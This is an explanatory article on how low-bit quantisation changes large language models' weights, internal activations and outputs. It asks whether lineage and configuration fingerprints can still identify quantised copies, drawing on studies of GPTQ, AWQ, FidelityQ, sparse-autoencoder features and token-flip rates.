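# Do model fingerprints survive extreme quantisation?

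## What do quantisation and fingerprints mean for a neural network?

Quantisation shrinks a neural network by storing its numbers with fewer bits. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, holds billions or trillions of these numbers, and developers usually store each one in 16 bits. Using four bits instead cuts the memory needed by about three quarters. Some models go lower, such as QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a version of Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It stores most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion numbers at 2.5 bits each, so that the model fits on one server with eight graphics processors.

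A model fingerprint is a measurable property that identifies a model. Developers use fingerprints to find unlicensed copies of their models. Customers and regulators can use them to check which model a company is really running. Quantisation makes both harder because it changes nearly every number in the network, even though the network still comes from the same training. Extreme quantisation, meaning three bits per number or fewer, changes the numbers so much that many networks stop working properly.

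### From weights to words

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by multiplying and adding. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training sets them. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) gives a simple example in which an input of 2.0 times a weight of 0.5 makes an output of 1.0. The numbers that pass between the network's layers are its activations. Activations change with the text the user types, but weights don't.

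A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, its last layer produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The software that runs the model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less common.

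Rounding the weights shifts the logits. Under greedy decoding, a shift changes the output only if it is large enough to overcome the margin, the gap between the logits of the model's first and second choices. Once one token changes, the quantised model continues from a different text, so its output can diverge further from the original model's. Sampling adds a separate difficulty because the same model can give different answers to the same question even when its weights haven't changed.

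### Rounding to fewer bits

With *b* bits a computer can tell apart at most 2^*b* values. That allows 256 values at eight bits, 16 at four bits and only four at two bits. The simplest way to fit a network's weights into so few values is round-to-nearest. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, compute a step size Δ from the largest weight and round every weight to a whole number of steps:

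Δ = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)  q = round(w / Δ)

The file stores the small integers q and Δ. When the model runs, the software multiplies each q by Δ, so each weight w becomes ŵ = q × Δ. The table applies this to the four weights 0.9, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.05. Its last column gives the sum of the four results, which is the output of a unit that receives an input of 1 through each weight.

| Bit-width | Step Δ | First weight | Second | Third | Fourth | Sum |
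|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.900 | −0.310 | 0.120 | −0.050 | 0.660 |
| 8 bits | 0.0071 | 0.900 | −0.312 | 0.120 | −0.050 | 0.659 |
| 4 bits | 0.129 | 0.900 | −0.257 | 0.129 | 0 | 0.771 |
| 2 bits | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |

At four bits, the largest weight is seven steps from zero, so a step is 0.9 / 7, or about 0.129. The weight −0.31 lies 2.41 steps below zero and rounds to −2 steps, or −0.257. At two bits, the divisor 2^(b−1) − 1 is 1, so the step is as large as the largest weight. Every weight with a magnitude below 0.45 then rounds to zero, which leaves 0.9 as the only nonzero weight.

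This result depends partly on the formula, which places its levels evenly around zero, so it uses only three of the four values that two bits allow. *Enhancing Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models Through Saliency-Aware Partial Retraining* (2025) describes a common variant with a "zero point", an offset that fits the levels to the actual range of the weights. Spreading four levels over the range from −0.31 to 0.9 turns the four weights into 0.807, −0.403, 0 and 0. Two of them now remain nonzero, although both have changed noticeably.

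Giving different weights different scales helps more. In the example, one large weight sets the step for three small ones. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of 200 works, identifies such outliers as the main obstacle at low bit-widths, because a single outlier forces every ordinary value that shares its scale onto a coarse grid. If the first two weights share one scale and the last two share another, the second pair gets a step of 0.12 at two bits, and the third weight keeps its exact value. The number of weights that share a scale is called the group size, or block size.

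Smaller groups need more storage. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, point out that one 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 16/64 = 0.25 bits per weight. The extra storage can be worthwhile. In their tests on Pythia models at four bits, cutting the group size from 1,024 to 64 raised accuracy almost as much as adding a fifth bit would have.

"Four bits" therefore covers several formats, which can round the same weight to different values. INT4 uses evenly spaced integers, as in the table. MXFP4 is a floating-point format whose codes represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with either sign, so its levels are closer together near zero. Each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. *QATFactory* (2026) compares MXFP4 with two other popular formats, NVFP4 and Q4_K. NVFP4 uses the same sixteen codes, but its blocks hold only 16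 values and it adds a further scale for the whole weight matrix. Q4_K groups 256 weights into a super-block of eight smaller blocks and quantises the scales as well.

### Choosing the rounding with sample text

Round-to-nearest rounds each weight independently. Calibrated quantisation first runs sample text through the model and uses the resulting activations to choose the rounding or the scales. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) tries to preserve each layer's output rather than its individual weights. It tries to minimise the squared difference ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W is the layer's original weights, Ŵ is the rounded weights and X is the sample inputs. It rounds the weights column by column, and after each column it adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error.

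Suppose the inputs to the four weights always rise and fall together, and GPTQ rounds the weights to four bits. The first weight needs no correction. Rounding the second from −0.31 to −0.257 makes the sum 0.053 too high, so GPTQ lowers the two remaining weights to compensate. The third still rounds to 0.129, which is again too high, so GPTQ lowers the last weight further. That weight has now moved from −0.05 to −0.111, and it rounds to −0.129 instead of zero. This leaves it further from its original value than plain rounding would, but the sum is 0.643, much closer to the true 0.66 than the 0.771 in the table.

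Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, found that roughly 1% of the weights matter far more than the rest. AWQ uses the sample text to find these weights by looking for the largest activations, not the largest weights. It multiplies these weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching activations by the same factor, so the layer's output would be unchanged without rounding. In the four-bit example, doubling −0.05 gives −0.1, which rounds to −0.129. Halving that gives −0.064, where plain rounding gave zero.

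AWQ can preserve a model's performance much better than round-to-nearest. Lin and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, on OPT-6.7B, an older model with 6.7 billion weights. Perplexity was 10.86 at 16 bits. At three bits with a group size of 128, round-to-nearest raised it to 23.54 and AWQ only to 11.39. Two copies of a model at the same bit-width can differ both in their weights and in how well they work, so a fingerprint that survives 3-bit quantisation by one method may not survive it by another.

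### Weights, activations and the cache

Engineers can quantise the activations as well as the weights. The shorthand W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. Quantising the weights alone saves memory and speeds up text generation, because the hardware spends most of that time fetching weights. Quantising the activations too lets the chip multiply in a faster, low-precision mode.

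Activations are harder to round than weights. Xiao and colleagues found activation outliers about 100 times larger than most other values, always in the same few channels. A channel is one position in the list of numbers that passes between layers. When they tested OPT-66B on four tasks, its average accuracy was 69.5% at 16 bits. With 8-bit activations, accuracy fell to 33.1% using a single scale for each matrix, but was 69.4% using a separate scale for each channel. Fast 8-bit hardware routines cannot use a separate scale for each channel, so their method, SmoothQuant, shrinks the outlier channels and enlarges the matching weights, which can still be rounded accurately.

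The key-value cache is a third place to save bits. Each time a language model generates a token, it needs certain activations, called keys and values, from every earlier token. The software keeps these in memory to avoid recomputing them, and for long texts the cache becomes very large. Its precision is a separate setting. The page for VESSL's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a converted copy of Kimi K3, lists 4-bit integers for weights, an 8-bit floating-point format for activations and, in the launch command, 8 bits for the cache.

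Even the 4-bit label applies to only part of that model. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. VESSL's copy stores these routed experts at four bits. It keeps the attention layers, the experts that every token passes through and the layer that produces the logits at higher precision. The experts make up the great majority of the model, so this still saves a lot of memory, but a fingerprint that relies on the attention layers would not depend on 4-bit weights there.

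### Models trained at low precision

GPTQ and AWQ are post-training methods, which means they round a model's weights after it has been trained at high precision. The person who does the rounding is often not the person who trained the model. Frantar and colleagues quantised a model of 175 billion weights in about four hours on one graphics processor, so almost anyone can make a quantised copy.

Developers can also build the rounding into training, which is called quantisation-aware training. As *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes it, the software rounds the experts' weights to MXFP4 and converts them back each time the model processes an example, so the model learns to work with rounded weights. Training uses slopes to work out how to change each weight, but rounding is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, computes the update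 as though no rounding had happened.

Several companies now publish models made this way. OpenAI post-trained its two open models with the experts in MXFP4, at 4.25 bits per weight including scales, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Moonshot's *Kimi K3* model card on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, lists MXFP4 for weights and an 8-bit format for activations. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 were also released with quantised weights.

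In these cases the original is itself a low-precision model. When a user in a discussion on the Moonshot AI page for Kimi K3 asked for the 16-bit version, another replied that with training of this kind "the 4-bit version is the model". This is nearly right, although quantisation-aware training also involves more precise weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the company DeepSeek, describes 32-bit "master" weights that training updates and 4-bit weights that the model uses to answer. Outsiders receive and run only the 4-bit weights.

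Converting such a release to a 16-bit file does not restore the lost detail. The *Kimi K2 Thinking* model card on Hugging Face explains how to unpack the model's 4-bit integers into 8 or 16 bits, which yields the same rounded values in a larger file. Moonshot also ran all of the model's published benchmarks at four bits. For a release like this, "full precision" cannot simply mean 16 bits, and an investigator has to compare a suspected copy with the version the developer published.

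Models can also be trained using low-precision arithmetic. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) reports a final validation loss, a measure of prediction error, of 3.335 for a 20-billion-weight model trained in MXFP4 and 3.328 for the same model trained at 16 bits.

Ternary models are the best-known case below four bits. Each weight is −1, 0 or +1, multiplied by a scale. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of information, which explains the name "1.58-bit model". BitNet b1.58 was trained under this restriction. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Scaling Post-Training Ternarization to Qwen3-8B*, instead converted an existing model after training. Their conversion needed about 1.64 bits per weight in the layers it covered, because some weights received a second set of ternary values. It left the table that turns tokens into numbers, the output layer, the activations and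 the cache at 16 bits. The packed file was 8.24 GiB, against 16.9 GB before packing, so the model was about half the size of the 16-bit one, rather than the tenth that 1.58 bits per weight would suggest.

### Two kinds of fingerprint

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) defines a model fingerprint as a distinctive and verifiable signature, and divides fingerprints by origin. A natural fingerprint ("intrinsic" in the paper) already exists in the trained model, for example in the pattern of its weights or in its typical answers to a set of test questions. The owner adds a planted fingerprint ("invasive") on purpose, for instance by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret prompt.

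Fingerprints also differ in purpose, and this division matters more for quantisation. An owner who wants to trace copies needs a lineage fingerprint, one that stays the same in every model derived from the same trained weights. In January 2024, for example, an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model that an employee of a partner firm had leaked. Anyone who takes a model like this can also quantise it, so a lineage fingerprint that disappears at four bits, or at two, gives the owner little protection.

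A customer or a regulator instead needs a fingerprint that changes when a model is quantised. Suppose a regulator has tested a model for safety and a company then serves a cheaper, quantised version. The company is in one sense using the right weights, but the regulator's results may no longer apply. Detecting this requires a configuration fingerprint, which changes with the precision, the settings or the hidden instructions that a company gives the model. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) formalised this idea for regulators.

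The question "is it the same model?" therefore has two answers. Kimi K2 Instruct has a trillion weights, and Hugging Face hosts a copy, *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16*, with the weights reduced from 16 bits to 4. Every weight in the copy comes from a weight in the original, so a good lineage test should report a match. The copy also computes slightly different logits for the same text, which can change its answers, so a good configuration test should report a mismatch. The two results do not contradict each other, and either could be useful in a dispute. It would be wrong, though, to take the lineage match as proof that a customer got the 16-bit model, or the configuration mismatch as proof that the copy came from somewhere else.

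Models published at four bits make the second question harder to pose. The deployment on Hugging Face's *kimi k3 nvfp4* page has weights that are bit-for-bit identical to Kimi K3's, but it computes with 16-bit activations where Moonshot specified eight bits, which makes it more precise than the original. VESSL's copy starts from Moonshot's 4-bit weights and rounds them again, from MXFP4 in groups of 32 to INT4 in groups of 128. A test that only looked for signs of 4-bit weights could not distinguish either of them from the original, which also has 4-bit weights. The name a model is served under is not a reliable guide either. VESSL discloses on its page what the copy is, but the command it suggests there serves the copy to users under the name of Moonshot's original.

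### Access and error rates

The investigator's access to a model determines what a test can measure. White-box access means having the model's weights and internal values, as anyone who has downloaded its files does. Black-box access means seeing only the outputs. Some services return only text, while others also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which reveals far more than text alone. Investigators often have different access to the two models they are comparing. For example, a customer may have all the weights of the open model that a provider claims to run, but see only the provider's replies.

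Nearly every fingerprint test produces a score, such as the similarity between two models, and someone must choose the threshold at which it counts as a match. A lineage test is positive when it finds that one model derives from another, while a configuration test is usually positive when it finds that the service differs from the reference. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the test catches, and the false positive rate is the share of other cases that it flags by mistake. A stricter threshold for a positive result lowers both rates, so they need to be read together.

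A test with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. An owner might scan 10,000 public models, 10 of which derive from hers, with a test that catches 90% of real copies and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. She would find nine of the copies but also flag about 100 unrelated models, so only about one in twelve flagged models would be a real copy. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, she would still find the nine copies but flag only about one unrelated model.

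Both rates are measured on particular models and may not hold for others. A lineage test that recognised every 8-bit and 4-bit copy in an experiment still has an unknown true positive rate at two bits. Configuration tests also risk false positives because two runs of the same model at the same precision can give slightly different numerical outputs, depending on the hardware, the other requests the server is handling, and caching. The size of that difference is the noise floor. If the threshold is below the noise floor, the test would flag providers who had changed nothing. A quantised copy whose outputs differ from the original's by less than the noise floor would pass as the original.

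## What happens inside a network as precision falls?

A language model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, for every token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. Both parts add their results to the list, and the output layer turns the final list into logits. Rounding the weights introduces an error into each of these additions. At four bits the errors usually distort the computation but leave it recognisable, while at two bits, with the standard methods, they can replace it with something unrelated. A fingerprint test based on internal activity needs some of the original activity to remain.

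### Factual recall at four bits and at two

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, compared the two cases in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They quantised the weights with GPTQ, using a group size of 128, and left the activations at 16 bits. They then tested whether the model could predict the right next token after prompts such as "The capital of France is". The 16-bit model got 7,777 facts right. Of these, the 4-bit copy got 5,661 right, a loss of 27%, and the 2-bit copy got none.

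Most of the measurements use the 2,116 facts that the 4-bit copy missed, so they show that copy at its worst. One measure is the correct token's rank when the whole vocabulary is sorted by score. In the 4-bit copy, the correct token usually stayed near the top, often in the first five. In the 2-bit copy, it fell into the thousands, and the model mostly produced common tokens such as "the" or a full stop.

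The researchers also used a technique known as the logit lens, which applies the output layer to the residual stream after every layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the 4-bit copy, the correct answer's probability rose in the middle and late layers, as in the original, but it rose less and other tokens overtook it. In the 2-bit copy, it stayed near zero at every layer.

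When a quantised model fails to produce the right answer, an early layer may have failed, or the later layers may be unable to use what they receive. Activation patching separates these possibilities. The researchers ran the same sentence through the original model and the quantised one, then replaced the quantised model's residual stream at one layer and one token with the original's. If this restores the right answer, the rest of the network still works. In the 4-bit model, patching an early layer at the last token of the subject (the end of "France", say) made the correct answer much more likely. The same patch had little effect in the 2-bit model, so its later layers could not use correct information even when they received it.

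In a related test, Zhou and colleagues set activations to zero to find out which ones the answer depended on. The 4-bit copy depended on the same tokens and layers as the original, while the 2-bit copy showed no clear pattern. The 2-bit result is weak evidence, though, because the test measures how far the correct answer's probability drops, and in that copy that probability was already close to zero.

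### Attention, gates and directions

A layer divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to one. The entropy of these shares measures how evenly they are spread. Zhou and colleagues divided the entropy by its maximum, so that 0 means all the attention is on one token and 1 means every token gets the same share. The 4-bit copy's entropy was only slightly above the original's. The 2-bit copy's entropy was high in every layer, and where its attention was still concentrated, it was often on different tokens than in the original.

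Each neuron in Llama's feed-forward layers has a gate, a number that lets the neuron's signal through when positive and mostly suppresses it when negative. An error that changes the gate's sign therefore switches the neuron on or off. In the 2-bit copy, more than 30% of the gates changed sign, compared with the 50% expected if the signs were random.

With so many gates wrong, different neurons become active. The researchers compared the most active 1% of neurons in each model by dividing the number in both groups by the number in either. This ratio was about 0.1 for the 2-bit copy, so two groups of 100 neurons would share only about 18. They then compared the feed-forward part's output with the original's using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was about 0.8 at four bits, even on missed facts, and near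 zero at two bits.

The last group of measures concerns the whole pattern of activations over many sentences. For each quantised copy, Zhou and colleagues found the 50 directions in which the activations varied most and scored their overlap with the original model's from 0 to 1. The 4-bit copy scored above 0.8 and the 2-bit copy near zero. The main directions of the error (the quantised activations minus the original ones) overlapped with those of the original activations by about 0.3 at four bits and about 0.8 at two.

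They interpret the 4-bit error as similar to random noise and the 2-bit error as directly interfering with the model's main features. Both interpretations need some care. Two random sets of 50 directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions would overlap by only about 0.01, so the 4-bit error's overlap of 0.3 is far above chance. The 2-bit error's overlap of 0.8 partly reflects the loss of the original signal. If the quantised activations no longer contain that signal, subtracting the original activations from them leaves it in the error with its sign reversed.

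### Why only one kind of damage can be repaired

Zhou and colleagues conclude that quantised networks fail in two ways. In signal degradation, typical of their 4-bit copies, the network still carries out the same computation, but accumulated error weakens the result. In computation collapse, which they saw at two bits, the network's parts stop working and the signal disappears in the early layers.

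They tested this distinction by trying to repair the copies without retraining. In the 4-bit Llama, they first restored the first two layers to eight bits, which raised the average to 4.25 bits per weight and recovered 67.91% of the missed facts. They then found the layer with the most confident prediction and multiplied its logits by three, which raised the share of recovered facts to 75.19%. Similar repairs recovered between 64% and 81% of the missed facts in three other models. These percentages cover only facts that the 4-bit copies missed, so they don't show whether the repair changed answers that were already right.

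Nothing comparable worked at two bits. Amplification can rescue an answer that is present but too weak, but the 2-bit copy had no answer to amplify. Rounding only the first of Llama's 32 layers to two bits, with the rest kept at 16, reduced accuracy on the 5,661 easier facts from 100% to 65.47%. Rounding the first two layers reduced it to 41.65%, and rounding the first six reduced it to 2.51%. When the researchers instead kept the early layers at eight or four bits, the activations stayed close to the original model's until they reached the first 2-bit layer, where they diverged immediately. Adding a small high-precision correction to the weights, with a method called EoRA, did not help either.

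The pattern also appeared with AWQ. Its 4-bit copy recalled 28.17% of the 2,116 facts that GPTQ's 4-bit copy had missed, its 3-bit copy recalled 18.01%, and its 2-bit copy recalled none. The 3-bit copy behaved like a weaker version of the 4-bit one. At two bits, nearly 80% of the gates in the middle layers changed sign, many more than reported for GPTQ.

### Features fade gradually

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tracked the internal changes in smaller steps, from eight bits to four. He used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use them because a feature is often easier to interpret than a neuron.

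Duan used unmodified autoencoders that others had trained on two full-precision models, Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B. He passed the same text through each original model and its copies, which were quantised by round-to-nearest with one scale for each output channel. He then measured the correlation between each feature's activity in the original and in the copy. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "damaged" if it was below 0.5, and was "degraded" if it was in between. As a check, he compared a full-precision model with itself and got a correlation of 1 for every feature.

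| Bit-width | Pythia-70M: survived | Pythia-70M: damaged | Gemma-2-2B: survived | Gemma-2-2B: damaged | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

The exact shares depend on the cut-offs. For Pythia at six bits, 80% of features would count as surviving with a cut-off of 0.8, but only 44% with a cut-off of 0.95. The decline is gradual with either cut-off, and most of the features that did not survive at six bits were only degraded.

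At seven bits, Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6% although 18.7% of its features had degraded. The improvement held across five samples of text and under a second method of calculating perplexity. It is still weak evidence that quantisation helped, because the original model's perplexity was 458 by the first method and 46 by the second, both very high for a model of this size. Duan does not present these figures as comparable with published benchmarks. In Pythia, perplexity rose at every step. The feature measurements don't depend on the perplexity calculation, and they show that a model's internal activity can change while its perplexity stays the same or even improves.

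The weights changed much less than the features. In Gemma at four bits, the rounded weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the originals, yet only 12.4% of the features survived. Small errors in many weights add up as the model runs. In Pythia at five bits, 94.7% of features survived at one layer, but only 38.0% survived two layers deeper. A lineage fingerprint that compares weights may therefore survive quantisation that breaks one based on deep activations.

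Strong features lasted longer as precision fell. Duan divided Gemma's features into four equal groups by their highest activation in the original model. At six bits, 92% of the strongest group survived, compared with 5% of the weakest. He also tried pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, at a level that raised perplexity by about as much as 6-bit rounding. The two methods damaged largely the same features, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the damage scores. A list of damaged features would therefore be poor evidence that someone had quantised a model rather than pruned it.

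### Why rounding activations adds damage

Zhou's group and Duan both rounded only weights. Activations are harder to round because of their outliers, which *TWLA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) links to the shape of the distributions. The weights in a channel usually follow something close to a bell curve, while activations have heavy tails, so extreme values are much more common. Someone who quantises weights can also inspect every value in advance, which is impossible for activations.

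A common remedy is to rotate the activations before rounding them and apply the matching rotation to the weights. Without rounding, the two rotations cancel and the layer's output stays the same. For example, rounding the activations 8, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.2 to four bits with a shared scale gives a step of 8/7, or about 1.14, and the three small values all become zero. A suitable rotation turns the four numbers into 4.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 4.0. The step is now 0.6, so they round to 4.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 4.2. Rotating these back gives 8.1, 0.3, −0.3 and 0.3, so the small values no longer become zero.

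Rotation helps some layers more than others. Zhao and colleagues found that the layers that benefit least can start a cascade of errors, because an error in one layer's output changes the next layer's inputs. Their method therefore gives different layers different activation bit-widths and accounts for how neighbouring layers interact.

In *The Rescue Effect*, Nam and Choi (2026) measured how quantisation error accumulates across the layers of CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer model that matches images with text. They quantised its image network to eight bits and ran 10,000 images through the original and quantised versions. At each layer, they divided the size of the accumulated error by the size of the change the layer normally makes to its input. The ratio was below 10% in the early layers, rose sharply after layer 8 and reached 52% at layer 11. The error at layer 9 was about twice that at layer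 8, which Nam and Choi attribute to outliers in the weights.

The 52% compares the error with one layer's update, but the full representation also contains the updates of all the layers before it. The ratio therefore doesn't support their claim that noise makes up more than half of the late representation. Their figures for the cosine similarity between the two versions are also hard to reconcile. In one place it falls from 0.589 at the input to 0.421 at the end, and in another it is about 0.93 at layers 8 to 10.

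Nam and Choi say they quantised only weights, but the PyTorch routine they used normally also rounds each layer's input activations to eight bits. The growing ratio is good evidence that error builds up with depth, but it doesn't show how much of the error comes from the activations.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *FidelityQ*. They rounded the weights of several models to two bits, and then also rounded the activations and the key-value cache to four bits. The table gives perplexity for their method, FidelityQ, and for QuaRot, an earlier method based on rotation.

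| Model and method | Original, 16 bits | 2-bit weights only | 2-bit weights, 4-bit activations and cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, FidelityQ | 5.47 | 6.62 | 6.96 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, QuaRot | 5.47 | 24.52 | 47.23 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, FidelityQ | 6.14 | 9.63 | 10.76 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, QuaRot | 6.14 | 22.90 | 805.62 |

The additional rounding had little effect on FidelityQ, but QuaRot's copy of LLaMA-3-8B went from poor to useless. Chen and colleagues lowered the precision of the activations and the cache together, so their results don't show which change did more harm. An error in the cache has more time to spread, though, because it can affect every later token.

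### Does collapse belong to the bit-width or to the method?

In the same tests, LLaMA-2-7B could still work with two-bit weights and 16-bit activations, depending on how the weights were rounded. Round-to-nearest with groups of 64 weights raised perplexity from 5.47 to 431.97, and GPTQ raised it to 29.83. FidelityQ raised it only to 6.62, and QuIP#, which rounds groups of weights together using a shared table of patterns, to 6.66.

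The difference comes largely from where a method places its four values. If a row of weights follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and its largest weight is 4σ, plain 2-bit rounding with evenly spaced levels uses a step of 4σ. It turns every weight between −2σ and 2σ into zero, which is about 95% of the row, and the squared error is about 86% of the weights' variance. The best four values for a bell curve are about ±0.45σ and ±1.51σ, and they reduce the squared error to about 12% of the variance.

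FidelityQ first rotates the weights, which brings the distribution of each row closer to a bell curve. It then fits four levels to each row, two positive values and their negatives. On LLaMA-2-7B this gave a perplexity of 7.78, compared with 9.56 for an otherwise similar method with evenly spaced levels. Neither involved training. Chen and colleagues then lowered the 7.78 to 6.62 by adjusting the fitted values on 4,096 text samples where the copy and the original disagreed strongly. They did not retrain the original weights or change which of the four levels each weight was assigned.

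Computation collapse is thus easier to avoid than to repair. Zhou and colleagues started from copies in which GPTQ had already destroyed the signal, while Chen and colleagues went back to the original weights and rounded them differently. Zhou and colleagues also say that their failure modes are not strictly tied to particular bit-widths. But Chen and colleagues did not measure gate flips or try activation patching, so it remains unknown how closely a good 2-bit copy follows the original's internal computation.

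Zhou and colleagues tested four models, including Qwen3-8B, and report that every 2-bit version failed. Malik and colleagues converted Qwen3-8B to ternary weights, at about 1.64 bits per weight in the layers they covered, and it still averaged 64.6% on eight tasks, against 72.4% for the original. They used the weight-quantisation part of TWLA, which rotates each row so that its weights cluster around three values, then fits a scale and an offset to the row. A step based on GPTQ compensates for the remaining error.

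Malik and colleagues' failed attempt to recover the ternary pattern from the finished weights shows how much depends on the exact values. When they fitted a single simplified grid to the weights, the relative error was 50.5%, and perplexity rose from about 12.8 to about 18,477. Larger models may also keep more of their accuracy. After allowing for guessing, the 8-billion-weight model kept 78.5% and a 4-billion-weight version kept 69.6%, although this comparison covers only two models, with one run of each.

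Precision collapse, the abrupt loss of function at very low precision, depends on the bit-width, the quantisation method and the model. With fewer bits, a poor choice of quantised values is more likely to cause it. An investigator can't conclude from a "2-bit" label alone that a suspected copy has stopped computing what the original computed.

### A cliff in recall and a slope in features

Zhou and colleagues found a sudden drop between the higher bit-widths and two bits, while Duan found a steady decline and argues against a sharp precision limit. They disagree partly because they tested different ranges. Duan stopped at four bits, above the point where recall collapsed, and used much smaller models and a simpler rounding method, so his results can't rule out a sudden drop at two bits. Even before the drop, the 4-bit Llama had already lost 27% of the facts.

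The two studies also measure different things. Under greedy decoding, a fact with a large margin can survive a lot of internal error with no change in the output, then disappear when a little more error uses up the margin. Duan's correlations measure the error even before the output changes. His survival rate also has a cut-off, but it covers thousands of features of different strengths, which cross the cut-off at different bit-widths.

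Each bit removed also adds more error than the last. In Gemma, the average weight error relative to the weights' size roughly doubled with each bit removed, from 1.2% at eight bits to 2.4% at seven, 4.9% at six, 10.0% at five and 21.4% at four. With the same evenly spaced levels, the step between levels would become 7/3 times as large from four bits to three, and three times as large again from three to two. At two bits, most weights round to zero. One would expect a smooth decline down to four bits before a collapse of this kind.

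Even in a copy that avoids collapse, some token probabilities change much more than others. Chen and colleagues compared the token probabilities of LLaMA-2-7B with those of a FidelityQ copy that had 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations and cache. The tenth of tokens with the largest differences accounted for 45% of the total difference, and the differences tended to be larger on tokens that the original predicted with confidence. A comparison of only a few tokens could therefore show close agreement or a large gap, depending on which tokens it included.

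## How does low precision change what a model says and does?

With greedy decoding, rounding changes a model's answer only where it shifts the logits enough to overcome the gap between the top two tokens. A change in the chosen token or answer is called a flip.

### Why near-ties flip first

Let *m* be the original model's margin, the first choice's logit minus the second's. Quantisation shifts both logits, so the margin becomes *m* + ε, where ε is the difference between the two shifts. The second choice overtakes the first when ε is below −*m*. If ε follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, then

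P(flip) = Φ(−*m*/*s*)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

A margin of 0.5 is two standard deviations when *s* = 0.25, and the choice flips 2.3% of the time. When *s* = 1, the same margin is half a standard deviation, and the choice flips 31% of the time. An exact tie flips half the time at any noise level, while a margin of 4 almost never flips at either value of *s*. A lineage fingerprint therefore works best with questions that the original model answers by a wide margin, and a configuration fingerprint works best with near-ties.

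Small flip rates add up over a long answer. If each token has an independent 1% chance of flipping, a 200-token greedy answer stays identical with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared replies of up to 128 tokens from three small chat models and their 8-bit copies. The prompts were harmful requests with the first few words of the reply already filled in. For the three models, 8%, 35% and 7% of the copies' replies matched the original's token for token. If every reply had reached 128 tokens, this would mean flip rates of about 2%, 0.8% and 2% per token.

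The 13% figure assumes every token carries the same risk. If half of the answers had no risk and the other half had a 2% risk per token, the average risk per token would still be 1%, but about 51% of answers would stay identical. Some texts do seem more prone to errors than others. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, by Chang, Zhang and colleagues, compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods and found that the two methods in a pair tended to make large errors on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82.

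The bell curve is also an approximation. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested it on reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models or choose between their outputs. Here the margin is the difference between two answers' scores. The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of model and method, which covered four 4-bit methods, typically by 20% to 45%. It was still right that flips happen mostly at small margins, since at least 89% of them had margins below 2*s*. Larger models had a smaller share of decisions with margins this small. Among the Qwen3 reward models in NF4, a 4-bit format, the share fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% at 8 billion.

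The formula was less accurate for language models that compare two answers and give a verdict. For Qwen2.5-3B with 4-bit round-to-nearest, it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would flip, but 37.6% did, some despite margins of three to five standard deviations. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) found a closer match in two models that fill in many tokens at once, with 4-bit weights and activations. About half of the choices with margins below 0.1 flipped, as the formula predicts for near-ties. But the paper fitted *s* to the observed flips, which makes a close match easier to get.

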